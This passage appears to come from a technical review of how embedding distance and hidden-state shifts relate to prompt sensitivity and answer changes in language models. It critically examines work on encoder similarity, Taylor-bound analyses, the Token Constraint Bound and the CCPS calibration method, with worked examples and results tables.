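Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, studied answers to questions, which is closer to how PBSS and SDM use encoders. They changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers, and a general sentence encoder gave the contradictory pairs a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. Encoders can be even less sensitive to negation in long sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about research grants differ only in using "may" or "may very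 well", and their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders distinguish between numbers, using 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20 per cent stake and a 5 per cent stake. Across 13 encoders and several number formats, the correct answer was placed closer to the question 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

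MiniLM-L6, which Li and colleagues used, scored 50.6 per cent on the original questions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger relative of the encoder in SDM, scored 53.7 per cent on those questions but about 70 per cent when the numbers were percentages. The task is somewhat harder than representing that two numbers differ, since the encoder must also represent which of them satisfies the condition. An encoder can therefore score 50 per cent even if the two answers have different embeddings.

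Encoders represent reversals of meaning to some extent. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that the usual tests do not separate meaning from wording, because people reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but rewrite most of it when they paraphrase. In one set of examples, reversed sentences shared about 72 per cent of their distinct tokens with the original, while faithful paraphrases shared only 6 per cent. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", for instance, left the similarity between the original and the reversal at 0.96 for one encoder.

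Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, using AUROC to measure how well similarity to the original separated faithful versions from reversed ones. With natural differences in wording, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 cases and never above 0.04, so nearly every reversal scored as more similar to the original than a real paraphrase did. When Frias matched the two kinds of version on how much wording they shared with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, but others stayed near chance. The test had only ten pairs of each kind, all from one author's project, so the exact values are uncertain.

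A model's answers to different prompts are not matched in wording. One pair may differ in a single number and another in every word, and the encoder will usually respond more strongly to the wording than to the number. DBPA has the same problem.

### Whether embedding distance indicates an error

General encoders still capture enough about answers to detect some errors. Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from six models, three of which answered questions about images, and measured how spread out the embeddings were. With a general encoder, this spread detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.68, ranging from 0.55 on WebQuestions to 0.79 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

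They then trained an encoder to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters. This raised the mean AUROC to 0.76 in a test that excluded the training questions and the model that answered them. Leaving out the question lowered the AUROC only to 0.74, so most of the gain came from the training examples.

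Adeola also retrained an encoder to give more weight to facts, with less success. The share of cases in which it scored the faithful rewrite above the version with a changed fact rose from 0.42 per cent to 29 per cent, but it became worse at some other tasks. For summaries of news articles, the correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because a summary leaves out most of the facts in the article. An encoder that penalizes omissions might also exaggerate the drift between a short correct answer and a long one.

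Hoche and colleagues measured spread as the distance between answers. SDM relies on the distance between answer and prompt, for which the evidence is more mixed. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, where a language model wrote the false answers, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88 to 97 per cent of pairs, depending on the encoder. For 212 pairs with false answers written by people, the range fell to 69 to 78 per cent. These human-written false answers were closer to the correct ones in embedding space, which made the two harder to distinguish.

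Those comparisons need a correct answer to the same question, which is unavailable when someone checks a new reply. A working detector must instead apply one threshold across many questions. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tests such detectors on systems that answer from retrieved documents, with thresholds set by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to guarantee a chosen error rate. The embedding-based detectors wrongly flagged 50 per cent of faithful answers on the WikiBio benchmark, 88 per cent on RAGTruth and all of them on HaluEval.

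## How a shift in hidden states relates to a change in output probabilities

PBSS and SDM use embeddings from a separate encoder that plays no part in generating the answer. A model computes its next-token probabilities from its hidden states, but a large shift in the hidden states does not necessarily cause a large change in the probabilities. Liu and Chu derived a relation between the shift and the change in probabilities, and measured its terms in 11 open models.

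### A limit on the change in log probability

Choose one layer of a model. Let $h_0$ be the hidden state there for the original prompt, $h_1$ the hidden state for the reworded one, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ the shift. The remaining layers act as a function that turns a hidden state into the log probability of some token $y$. The gradient $g$ of this function at $h_0$ lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state increases. For a small enough shift the function is nearly linear, so

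$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot \Delta h = \|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the shift. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which gives

$$|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)| \lesssim \|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

Liu and Chu call the right-hand side the upper bound. It omits the angle between the shift and the gradient, so it only limits the size of the change. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (1, 0). A shift of (0, 70) is perpendicular to the gradient, so it doesn't change the log probability to first order, although the bound is 70. A shift of (0.5, 0) is 140 times shorter but raises the log probability by 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 1.65.

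In a high-dimensional space, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given gradient. Hidden states in Llama3.2-3B have 3,072 numbers, and the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in that space is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. A random shift would therefore have about one fifty-fifth of the effect that the bound allows. Rewording a prompt doesn't move the hidden state at random, so the fraction for a reworded prompt could be much larger and has to be measured.

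In Liu and Chu's results, a higher bound did not always come with a larger change in log probability. For multiple-choice questions, they computed the bound and the actual change for the letter of the correct option, the letter of a wrong option and a random digit. The digit had the highest bound, but its log probability changed much less than either letter's. They attribute this to the low probability of digits at that point in the text. However, a low probability does not imply a small change in log probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds 0.69 nats, the same as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

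### How the shift grows from layer to layer

The 11 models belong to the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, and the largest has 4 billion parameters. Liu and Chu took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put every question into 12 templates. The token $y$ was normally the letter of the correct option. They also used 500 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset.

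In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the length of the shift grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but their product still increased. The bound rose across the layers in every model and on every multiple-choice set. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, and that this makes it hard to keep the change in log probability near zero.

They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained on small photographs in ten classes. Vectors for photographs of the same class moved closer together through the first three of the network's four stages and apart again in the last. But Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 and did not scale the language model's hidden states. Each transformer block adds its result to the vector it receives, so hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, and the distances between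 them grow even if the angles do not. Two vectors 10 degrees apart are 1.7 apart if both have length 10, and 70 apart if both have length 400. Without the lengths or angles, the growth in distance to 70 is weak evidence that the model separates the prompts.

Some of the shift may also come from the templates. Four of the twelve end in "Answer:", while others end with the text of the last option or with an instruction to reply with a letter. The final token therefore differs between templates, so its hidden state would differ even if the model treated the questions identically. As in log-likelihood scoring, the probability of a letter also depends on whether the template leads the model to begin its reply with one.

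The rise in the bound is harder to dismiss, because the product of the shift and the gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the hidden states. If all hidden states at a layer were twice as long and the next layer compensated, the shift would double, the gradient would halve and the product would stay the same. In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the shift suddenly shrinks at certain layers while the gradient jumps, as one would expect from a change of scale.

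The rise does not explain prompt sensitivity either. For a given pair of prompts, there is only one change in log probability, and each layer gives a separate limit on it. If all the limits were valid, only the lowest would matter, even if later layers gave looser ones. But they may not all be valid, because the derivation drops two terms that may be large.

### What the linear approximation leaves out

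One term the bound omits is the curvature of the function. Take a model that chooses between tokens A and B, and let $z$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The log probability of A is $-\log(1 + e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$ both tokens have probability 0.5 and the slope is 0.5, so the bound for a shift of 10 in $z$ is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ nats. If $z$ rises by 10, the log probability increases by only 0.69, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If $z$ falls by 10, the log probability drops by 9.3, nearly twice the bound.

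A guaranteed limit requires the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states. In this example that gradient is just under 1, which gives a limit of about 10. Liu and Chu use only the gradient at the original prompt. They justify ignoring the curvature by assuming that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, which conflicts with their conclusion that models push such prompts apart. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

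The formulas also omit the rest of the prompt. In them, $h$ is a single vector, apparently the hidden state at the last position, but the later layers also use information from all the earlier positions, which differ between the two prompts too. An experiment in Liu and Chu's appendix makes it possible to estimate how much this matters.

### Replacing one prompt's hidden state with another's

Liu and Chu ran the model on prompt A up to a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt B, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with its value in an ordinary run on prompt B. The table gives the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge.

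| Where the hidden state was replaced | Remaining difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 71% |

If these are natural logarithms, the correct letter's probability typically differed between the two prompts by a factor of about 12, which fell to about 2 after the latest replacement. The difference shrank in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice sets, and it shrank more with later replacements.

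Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that the length of the shift causes prompt sensitivity, but part of the result follows from the design. If they had replaced the hidden states at every position, the remaining layers would have received identical input and the difference would have been exactly zero at any depth. They evidently replaced only some of them, presumably the last. Even then, the difference must reach zero at the final layer, because the output depends only on the state replaced there. The experiment does show how early the difference shrinks. In Qwen1.5-4B, more than half of it was gone by halfway through the layers.

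The remaining differences also measure what the bound leaves out. Let $f_A(h)$ be the log probability when the model processes prompt A with $h$ as its last hidden state at the chosen layer. The full difference between the prompts is

$$f_B(h_B) - f_A(h_A) = \big[f_A(h_B) - f_A(h_A)\big] + \big[f_B(h_B) - f_A(h_B)\big]$$

The Taylor expansion approximates the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference that remains after the replacement, and it averages 1.66 at a quarter of the depth. A bound based only on the last position leaves out this difference. The omission matters most in the early layers, where the bound is lowest.

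Overwriting a hidden state changes both its direction and its distance from the other prompt's state, so researchers cannot attribute the effect to distance. Separating the two would require comparing shifts of equal length in different directions. Researchers come closer to this by adding a disturbance of a chosen size and recording how large it can be before the prediction changes.

### Which rewordings cause the largest shifts

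Liu and Chu compared seven kinds of prompt edits to find out which are riskiest. Three kinds changed one to three places in the body of the prompt: typing errors involving neighbouring keys, formatting errors such as extra spaces or stray capitals, and paraphrases in which GPT-5.4 replaced words with equivalents. In most combinations of model and dataset, typing errors caused the largest shift, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a misspelled word usually splits into different tokens.

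One study of hidden states concludes that typing errors are more likely than paraphrases to cause prompt sensitivity, but it compares only the length of the hidden-state shift, not the change in the output. The POSIX index, which uses output probabilities, has a higher range of values on MMLU for paraphrases than for spelling errors. The two studies used different models and paraphrases, so they do not contradict each other, but the prompt changes that shift hidden states the most may not be the ones that change outputs the most.

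The other four kinds of edit changed the template. Moving the instruction to choose an option from the end of the prompt to the beginning always caused a larger shift than adding a word such as "carefully" near the end. Replacing a word with a synonym had more effect in the first half of the template for some models and in the second half for others. The main text of Liu and Chu's paper reports larger shifts for changes of position than for synonyms, but the appendix reports the opposite in all cases.

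Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often templates change whether an answer is correct. For each question, it is the share of pairs of templates where one leads to a correct answer and the other does not. If a model is right under $k$ of 12 templates, the score is

$$\frac{k(12-k)}{66}$$

which is 0.17 for 11 correct answers and at most 0.55, for six. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Within each series, models with a higher bound (averaged over layers) tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text. Each series has only two or three models, so anything else that varies with model size could produce the same pattern. The comparison also leaves open whether, within one model, the questions with the largest shifts are those whose answers change.

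A further analysis divided the variance in the next token's logit between the template and the question. The template accounted for clearly more of the variance than the question did in every model except the two smaller GPT-2 ones. Logits can exaggerate the template's effect on the output, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a template that raises every token's logit by 5 increases the template's share of the variance without affecting the answer.

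### Large shifts behind a small divergence

The discrepancy can also run the other way, with a distribution that barely changes while the logits move a long way. Let the logits of tokens A and B be (10, 0) for one prompt and (20, 0) for another. The probability of B falls from about 0.000045 to 0.000000002, and the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is

$$0.99995 \ln\frac{0.99995}{1.00000} + 0.000045 \ln\frac{0.000045}{0.000000002} \approx 0.0004 \text{ nats}$$

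Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, A and B, and their logits change from (10, 0) to (20, 0). The KL divergence between the original and new distributions is about 0.0004 nats. A change from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is a tenth of the size, but its KL divergence is 0.12 nats, almost three hundred times as large. The first change lowers B's log probability by about 10 nats, but KL divergence weights that drop by B's original probability, which is only about 0.00005. The same shift in logits can therefore produce a much larger divergence when a model is undecided than when it is confident.

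If the next-token distributions for two prompts are exactly equal, the hidden states entering the output layer must normally be equal too. The output layer has a vector $u_y$ for every token, and the token's logit is $h \cdot u_y$ (some models add a constant, which makes no difference here). Equal probabilities mean equal differences between logits, so for every token $y$ and some fixed token $y_0$,

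$$(h_1 - h_0)\cdot(u_y - u_{y_0}) = 0$$

A model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in a hidden state, so the vectors $u_y - u_{y_0}$ usually span the hidden-state space. The equations then all hold only if $h_1 = h_0$, though hidden states in earlier layers can still differ. If the distributions are only close in KL, even the last hidden states can be far apart. For example, logits of (10, 0) and (20, 0) give nearly the same distribution.

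### Two models with similar outputs and different representations

Beatrix Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about pairs of models in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (She is not the Nielsen who wrote about the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence.) Their theory covers models that compute probabilities from products of hidden states and output vectors, including ordinary language models and many image classifiers.

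Subtracting one model's hidden states from another's is not a valid way to compare them, because each model has its own coordinates. Multiplying all of a model's hidden states by an invertible matrix, and its output vectors by the matching inverse, leaves every probability unchanged. Nielsen and colleagues therefore treat two sets of hidden states as equivalent if such a linear transformation maps one to the other. Earlier work had shown that models with exactly the same output distributions are equivalent, provided their vectors span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between output distributions does not guarantee even approximate equivalence.

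The proof constructs two models. In the first, the output vectors, one for each label, have equal length and are arranged around a circle. Each input's hidden state is closest in direction to the vector of its most probable label. In the second model, the labels change places on the circle and the hidden states move with them. The hidden state for an input labelled "cat" is still at the same angle to the "cat" vector, but the neighbouring label might now be "truck" instead of "dog". The two models therefore give each input the same most probable label but differ on the second most probable. As the output vectors get longer, the most probable label gets nearly all the probability, so the differences among the other labels contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence. The hidden states stay fixed as the output vectors lengthen, and no linear transformation relates the two models' arrangements.

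In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of hidden states are linear transformations of each other, never exceeded 0.001.

Two image classifiers trained separately on the same photographs showed a similar rearrangement. In one, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in the other between those of automobiles and horses. The classifiers performed about equally well, but the KL divergence between them was 1.1 nats, so they don't show that such a rearrangement can occur when the divergence is small.

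The theorem compares two models, not one model's responses to two prompts. A single model's output vectors are fixed, so a paraphrase cannot rearrange them. But the construction and the two-logit example both rely on the fact that differences among improbable tokens barely affect KL.

Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions that does limit how much the representations can differ. It measures how much the log probabilities of the two models vary relative to each other, and it weights improbable and probable tokens equally. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the hidden states have $M$ numbers, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. Since their measure of dissimilarity never exceeds 1, this limit is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which would be 0.00016 for Llama3.2-3B. The image classifiers had hidden states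 of two numbers, so the distance between them would have to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55. The theory covers only the last hidden states and the output layer.

### Internal changes that leave the answer the same

Large internal changes behind a stable answer also occur in trained models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) divides a model's output into contributions from combinations of input words. For two words, the usual definition of such an interaction is

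$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the output, such as a log probability, when only the named words are present and the others are masked. It is zero if the two words contribute independently. When small changes to the prompt, such as capitals or punctuation, left the final output the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the strongest interactions were still unstable.

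A model's output can stay the same while the interactions between words in the prompt change, because the output is the sum of those interactions and changes in a sum can cancel. For example, contributions of 2, 1 and −1 have the same sum as 0.5, 2.5 and −1. Interactions are computed from outputs on partly masked prompts, so their instability doesn't directly measure hidden states, but it does indicate that a model can reach the same answer from different combinations of words. In tests of 50 open models, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that larger model size, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, mainly by stabilizing interactions among few words.

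More direct evidence comes from latent-reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them as text. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing these vectors by a normal amount left the output distribution almost unchanged. In both latent-reasoning models tested, the distribution changed little from one vector step to the next, then changed abruptly when the model began to write. In ordinary models that write out their reasoning, it moved more smoothly towards the answer. The effect of a shift can therefore depend on when it occurs, although few widely used models reason in vectors.

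*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) proposes the Latent Diagnosis Flip Rate, which measures drift between input texts in the embedding space of a separate encoder, ClinicalBERT. It uses none of the hidden states of the models under test, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, so it does not show how a shift in those states relates to a change in the models' outputs. A program edits clinical notes by masking symptoms, negating them, substituting synonyms or altering numbers. ClinicalBERT turns each note into an embedding, and a simple classifier predicts a diagnosis from it. The flip rate is the share of notes for which the edits change this prediction.

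The models' output changed. Masking a symptom changes what a note means, and the diagnoses became less accurate as more symptoms were masked. The text of the original and edited notes remained highly similar. The published flip rates are also hard to reconcile with the definition. With no edits the rate should be zero, but it is 0.91, and it falls to 0.35 when all the medical terms are masked. Vijayaraj elsewhere describes the fall as the classifier ceasing to follow the language model's diagnosis, so the values probably measure agreement between the two. The distance an embedding moved was only weakly correlated with changes in diagnosis, a result that is relevant to hidden states by analogy.

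### Which shifts change the answer

For the top token to change, a shift has to overcome the margin between the two leading tokens. Let $m$ be the margin for the original prompt and $g_m$ its gradient with respect to the hidden state. To first order, the second token overtakes the first if

$$m + g_m \cdot \Delta h < 0$$

Whether a shift in the hidden state changes the answer depends on the shift's direction as well as its length and the margin. For example, with a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of (1, 0), a shift of (0, 70) does not change the answer, but a much shorter shift of (−0.5, 0) reverses it.

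*PSF-Med* (2026) looked for such a direction in MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. The study collected 158 cases where a paraphrase reversed a yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray, although the embeddings of the two questions had a similarity above 0.95. It then applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, at layer 17. One feature was repeatedly among those that changed most. It was active for formal clinical language and inactive for casual phrasing, and in a question about fluid around the lungs its activation went from almost zero to about 268. Because all 158 answers had changed, these cases alone can't show whether the feature changes less when the answer stays the same.

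Some hidden states contain information about whether a model's answer will change when the prompt is reformatted. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) trained a probe on the last hidden state of Gemma 3 4B as it read a medical case in one format, to predict whether its answer would change in another. In the late layers, the probe distinguished changed from unchanged answers with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.80, depending on the formats. For one pair of formats, 28 per cent of answers changed, and the probe's average precision was about 0.6, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking. The probe sees only the original prompt, so it does not measure a shift in hidden states. When the formatting instruction moved to the beginning of the prompt, the AUROC rose slightly for one change of format and fell by about 0.1 for another, where it was no longer significant.

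Simpler internal measures did much worse in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. The position of a hidden state along a few chosen directions distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. The margin on the original input was hardly more useful, since the proportion of answers that changed stayed between 0.48 and 0.60 whether the margin was small or large. If the shifts were usually larger than the margins, that could explain why near-ties did not change much more often than confident answers.

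## Disturbing hidden states directly to test how stable an answer is

Rewording a prompt changes the model's hidden states by an amount researchers don't control. They can instead keep the prompt fixed, disturb a hidden state directly and check whether the answer changes. Two recent methods apply this idea to the last layer's hidden state, just before the model converts it into logits. The Token Constraint Bound (TCB) is a formula for how large a disturbance the next-token prediction can withstand. CCPS pushes the hidden state in a chosen direction and uses a trained classifier to predict from the resulting changes whether the answer is correct.

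### The smallest shift that changes the top token

Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, with output vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$. If A leads, the gap between the two logits is $m = h \cdot (w_A - w_B)$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. The shortest way to close the gap is to move $h$ directly against $w_A - w_B$, and the length of that move is

$$r = \frac{m}{\|w_A - w_B\|}$$

For example, let $h = (2, -1)$, $w_A = (2, 1)$ and $w_B = (-1, -3)$. The logits are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2 and A has a probability of 0.88. The output vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so $r = 2/5 = 0.4$. Adding (−0.24, −0.32) to the hidden state makes both logits 2.2, and any further movement in that direction puts B ahead.

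With a full vocabulary, we compute $r$ for every competing token and take the smallest value, which may not belong to the runner-up. For example, a runner-up that trails by 2 logits, with an output vector at distance 1 from the leader's, needs a shift of 2, while a third token that trails by 3 logits at distance 5 needs a shift of only 0.6. These values are exact because the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state (taken after any final normalization).

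### Deriving the Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, proposed the TCB. Their paper, which is separate from Liu and Chu's, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as *How Stable is the Next Token?* They ask how far the hidden state can move before the whole list of next-token probabilities $o$ changes by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. For a small shift,

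$$\Delta o \approx J\,\Delta h$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, lists how fast each probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The row of $J$ for token $i$ is $o_i(w_i - \mu)$, where $\mu = \sum_j o_j w_j$ is the average output vector, weighted by probability. The length of $\Delta o$ is then at most the length of $\Delta h$ times the Frobenius norm of $J$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Setting this product equal to $\epsilon$ gives

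$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2}}$$

A token lowers the TCB most if it is probable and its output vector is far from the average. Tokens with tiny probabilities hardly matter, because the formula squares the probability. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula reduces to

$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,\|w_A - w_B\|}$$

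Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 in all their experiments, reasoning that only relative values matter. This is a very large tolerance, since two lists of probabilities can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The table compares the TCB with the smallest flip for output vectors 5 apart, as in the example.

| Logit gap | Probability of A | Smallest flip | TCB with $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 |
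| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 2 | 3,115 |

In every row, the top token changes well inside the supposed safe radius. Lowering $\epsilon$ doesn't fully fix this, because the linear approximation also fails. With a gap of 2, moving to a tie changes the probability vector by a length of 0.54, but the approximation gives only 0.30. Even with $\epsilon$ set to 0.54, the TCB is 0.73, almost twice the shift that produces the tie.

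### High values for undecided models

The TCB and the smallest flip agree on the order of the rows in the table, but with more tokens they can disagree. If $K$ tokens are equally probable and their output vectors all lie at distance $R$ from the average, the TCB is $\sqrt{K}/R$. A hundred-way tie therefore has a TCB seven times as high as a two-way tie, although the slightest shift can change the top token in both. The TCB is higher because each of the hundred probabilities is only 0.01, so none can fall by much. The TCB measures how stable the list of probabilities is, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a limit on disturbances to the leading prediction.

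Their own data show that a high TCB can come from a model that is nearly certain or from one that spreads probability over many tokens. They computed the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, which is 1 for a certain prediction and $K$ for a $K$-way tie. Over 309 varied prompts, the TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with effective vocabulary size and −0.40 with the logit gap, so a higher TCB mostly meant a less decided model. Over 360 prompts designed to produce confident predictions, the correlations were 0.08 with effective vocabulary size and 0.62 with the logit gap, so a higher TCB tended to mean a more decided model.

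Liu and colleagues also tested the role of the output vectors by moving those of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the leading token's vector, or the same distance away from it, while keeping the probabilities fixed. For 90 per cent of prompts, the TCB rose when the competitors moved closer and fell when they moved away. But in a real model the probabilities would change too. If $w_B$ moves halfway towards $w_A$, the logit gap and the distance between the vectors both halve, so the smallest change to the hidden state that lets B overtake A stays the same. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic of the formula but doesn't show that nearby competitors make the leading token harder to displace.

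### Comparisons with perplexity and accuracy

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The TCB also depends on the output vectors, so in principle it could reveal fragile predictions that perplexity misses. Liu and colleagues tested this with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MMLU and GSM8K questions. They compared a baseline prompt, prompts chosen for low perplexity of the correct answer, and prompts revised to raise both accuracy and the TCB. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy under small changes to the prompt, such as paraphrases, reordered examples or a distracting sentence.

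| Prompts | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | TCB | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55 | 0.25 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Guided by perplexity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Guided by TCB | 0.72 | 0.65 | 35.8 | 2.4 |

The gain in worst-case accuracy is large, but the TCB may not be the cause. To raise the TCB, Liu and colleagues rewrote worked examples, clarified instructions and sometimes added a step for the model to check itself. Any of these changes could make answers more robust even if nobody computed a TCB.

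Other results contradict the idea that a high TCB accompanies good answers. With baseline prompts on MMLU, questions classed as "very confident" had an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean TCB of 772, while "ambiguous" questions had an accuracy of 0.40 and a mean TCB of 1,983. The order was the same on GSM8K. This is odd because a high TCB was one of the criteria for the confident set. The averages for the ambiguous MMLU questions also conflict. Their mean logit gap is 1.5, which for a single prediction implies an effective vocabulary of at least 1.4, but the published mean is 1.01. Liu and colleagues call the table illustrative of the trends they observed, so it is weak evidence either way.

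They also varied the prompt for one arithmetic problem. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and makes $60 from 12 trees, so he trims an average of 20 branches per tree. The baseline prompt led to the correct answer with a TCB of 8.2. All seven altered prompts led to wrong answers with higher TCBs. One of them, which added the irrelevant fact that Felix works seven days a week, had a TCB of 47. The highest TCB was 49,450, with a logit gap of 11.3. If only the two leading tokens mattered, their output vectors would be about 1.1 apart, and the smallest hidden-state change that would flip the prediction would be about 10. The prediction was therefore stable, but far less so than the TCB suggests.

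In one test, the model had to repeat the word "banana" five times and then stop. The TCB dropped sharply at some steps, and Liu and colleagues point out that perplexity averaged over the whole text would hide these drops. But the drops often coincided with jumps in the probability of the second-best token, which anyone with token probabilities can monitor directly. A real example of a high-probability prediction that is fragile because of the output vectors would be a better argument for the TCB. Liu and colleagues give only an invented one, in which a model names cement as the main ingredient of concrete with a probability of 0.95 and a TCB of 1.8.

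### Learning from the response to a disturbance

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, developed CCPS, which takes its name from the title. It processes each token $t$ of an answer the model has already given. CCPS first computes the direction in which the token's probability falls most steeply,

$$d = \frac{-\nabla_h \log P(t \mid h)}{\|\nabla_h \log P(t \mid h)\|}$$

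It then moves the last hidden state along $d$ by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units and recomputes the logits each time. This requires only the output layer, so the model doesn't have to generate the answer again.

The gradient of the log probability is $w_t - \mu$, the vector that appears in the TCB. With two tokens, $d$ therefore points along the shortest route to a flip. With a full vocabulary, it points towards a weighted average of the competitors, and the distance to a flip along $d$ can be longer than the shortest distance to a flip. The steps are rather coarse. If the output vectors are 1 apart, the first step reverses any two-way choice in which the answer has a probability below 0.98.

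From the original and disturbed states, CCPS calculates 75 features per token. Twelve describe the undisturbed state, such as its entropy and logit gap. Three describe the disturbance as a whole, including the length at which the top token changes. The others are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, over the five steps, of quantities such as the logit gap after the disturbance or the KL and JS divergences from the original distribution. (One of these quantities is the distance the hidden state has moved. It follows the same five values for practically every token, so its four features carry no information.)

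A small neural network then learns to predict from the features whether the answer is correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first train part of the network to place correct answers far from incorrect ones, then train all of it on the correctness labels. The version for multiple-choice questions has 9,542 parameters. The version for longer answers has about 22,000 and processes the features token by token.

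All 75 features are computed from the original hidden state and the output layer, so disturbing the hidden state adds no information about how the model processed the prompt. It may still help by putting information already in the hidden state into a form that a small classifier can use.

### Calibration and error detection

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the classifiers on about 18,600 labelled answers per model and format, drawn from question sets that include ARC, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They tested the classifiers on 14,042 MMLU questions, in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and on 12,032 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro. Open-ended answers had at most 30 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

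The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A method that assigns 90 per cent confidence to answers that are right 80 per cent of the time has an ECE of 10 per cent. The table gives ECE and AUROC for CCPS and two baselines. LitCab learns an adjustment to the logits, and Calibration-Tuning (CT) trains the model to judge its own answers.

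| Test | Model | ECE, CCPS | ECE, LitCab | ECE, CT | AUROC, CCPS | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.3% | 45.6% | 12.1% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 5.8% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 43.2% | 45.2% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
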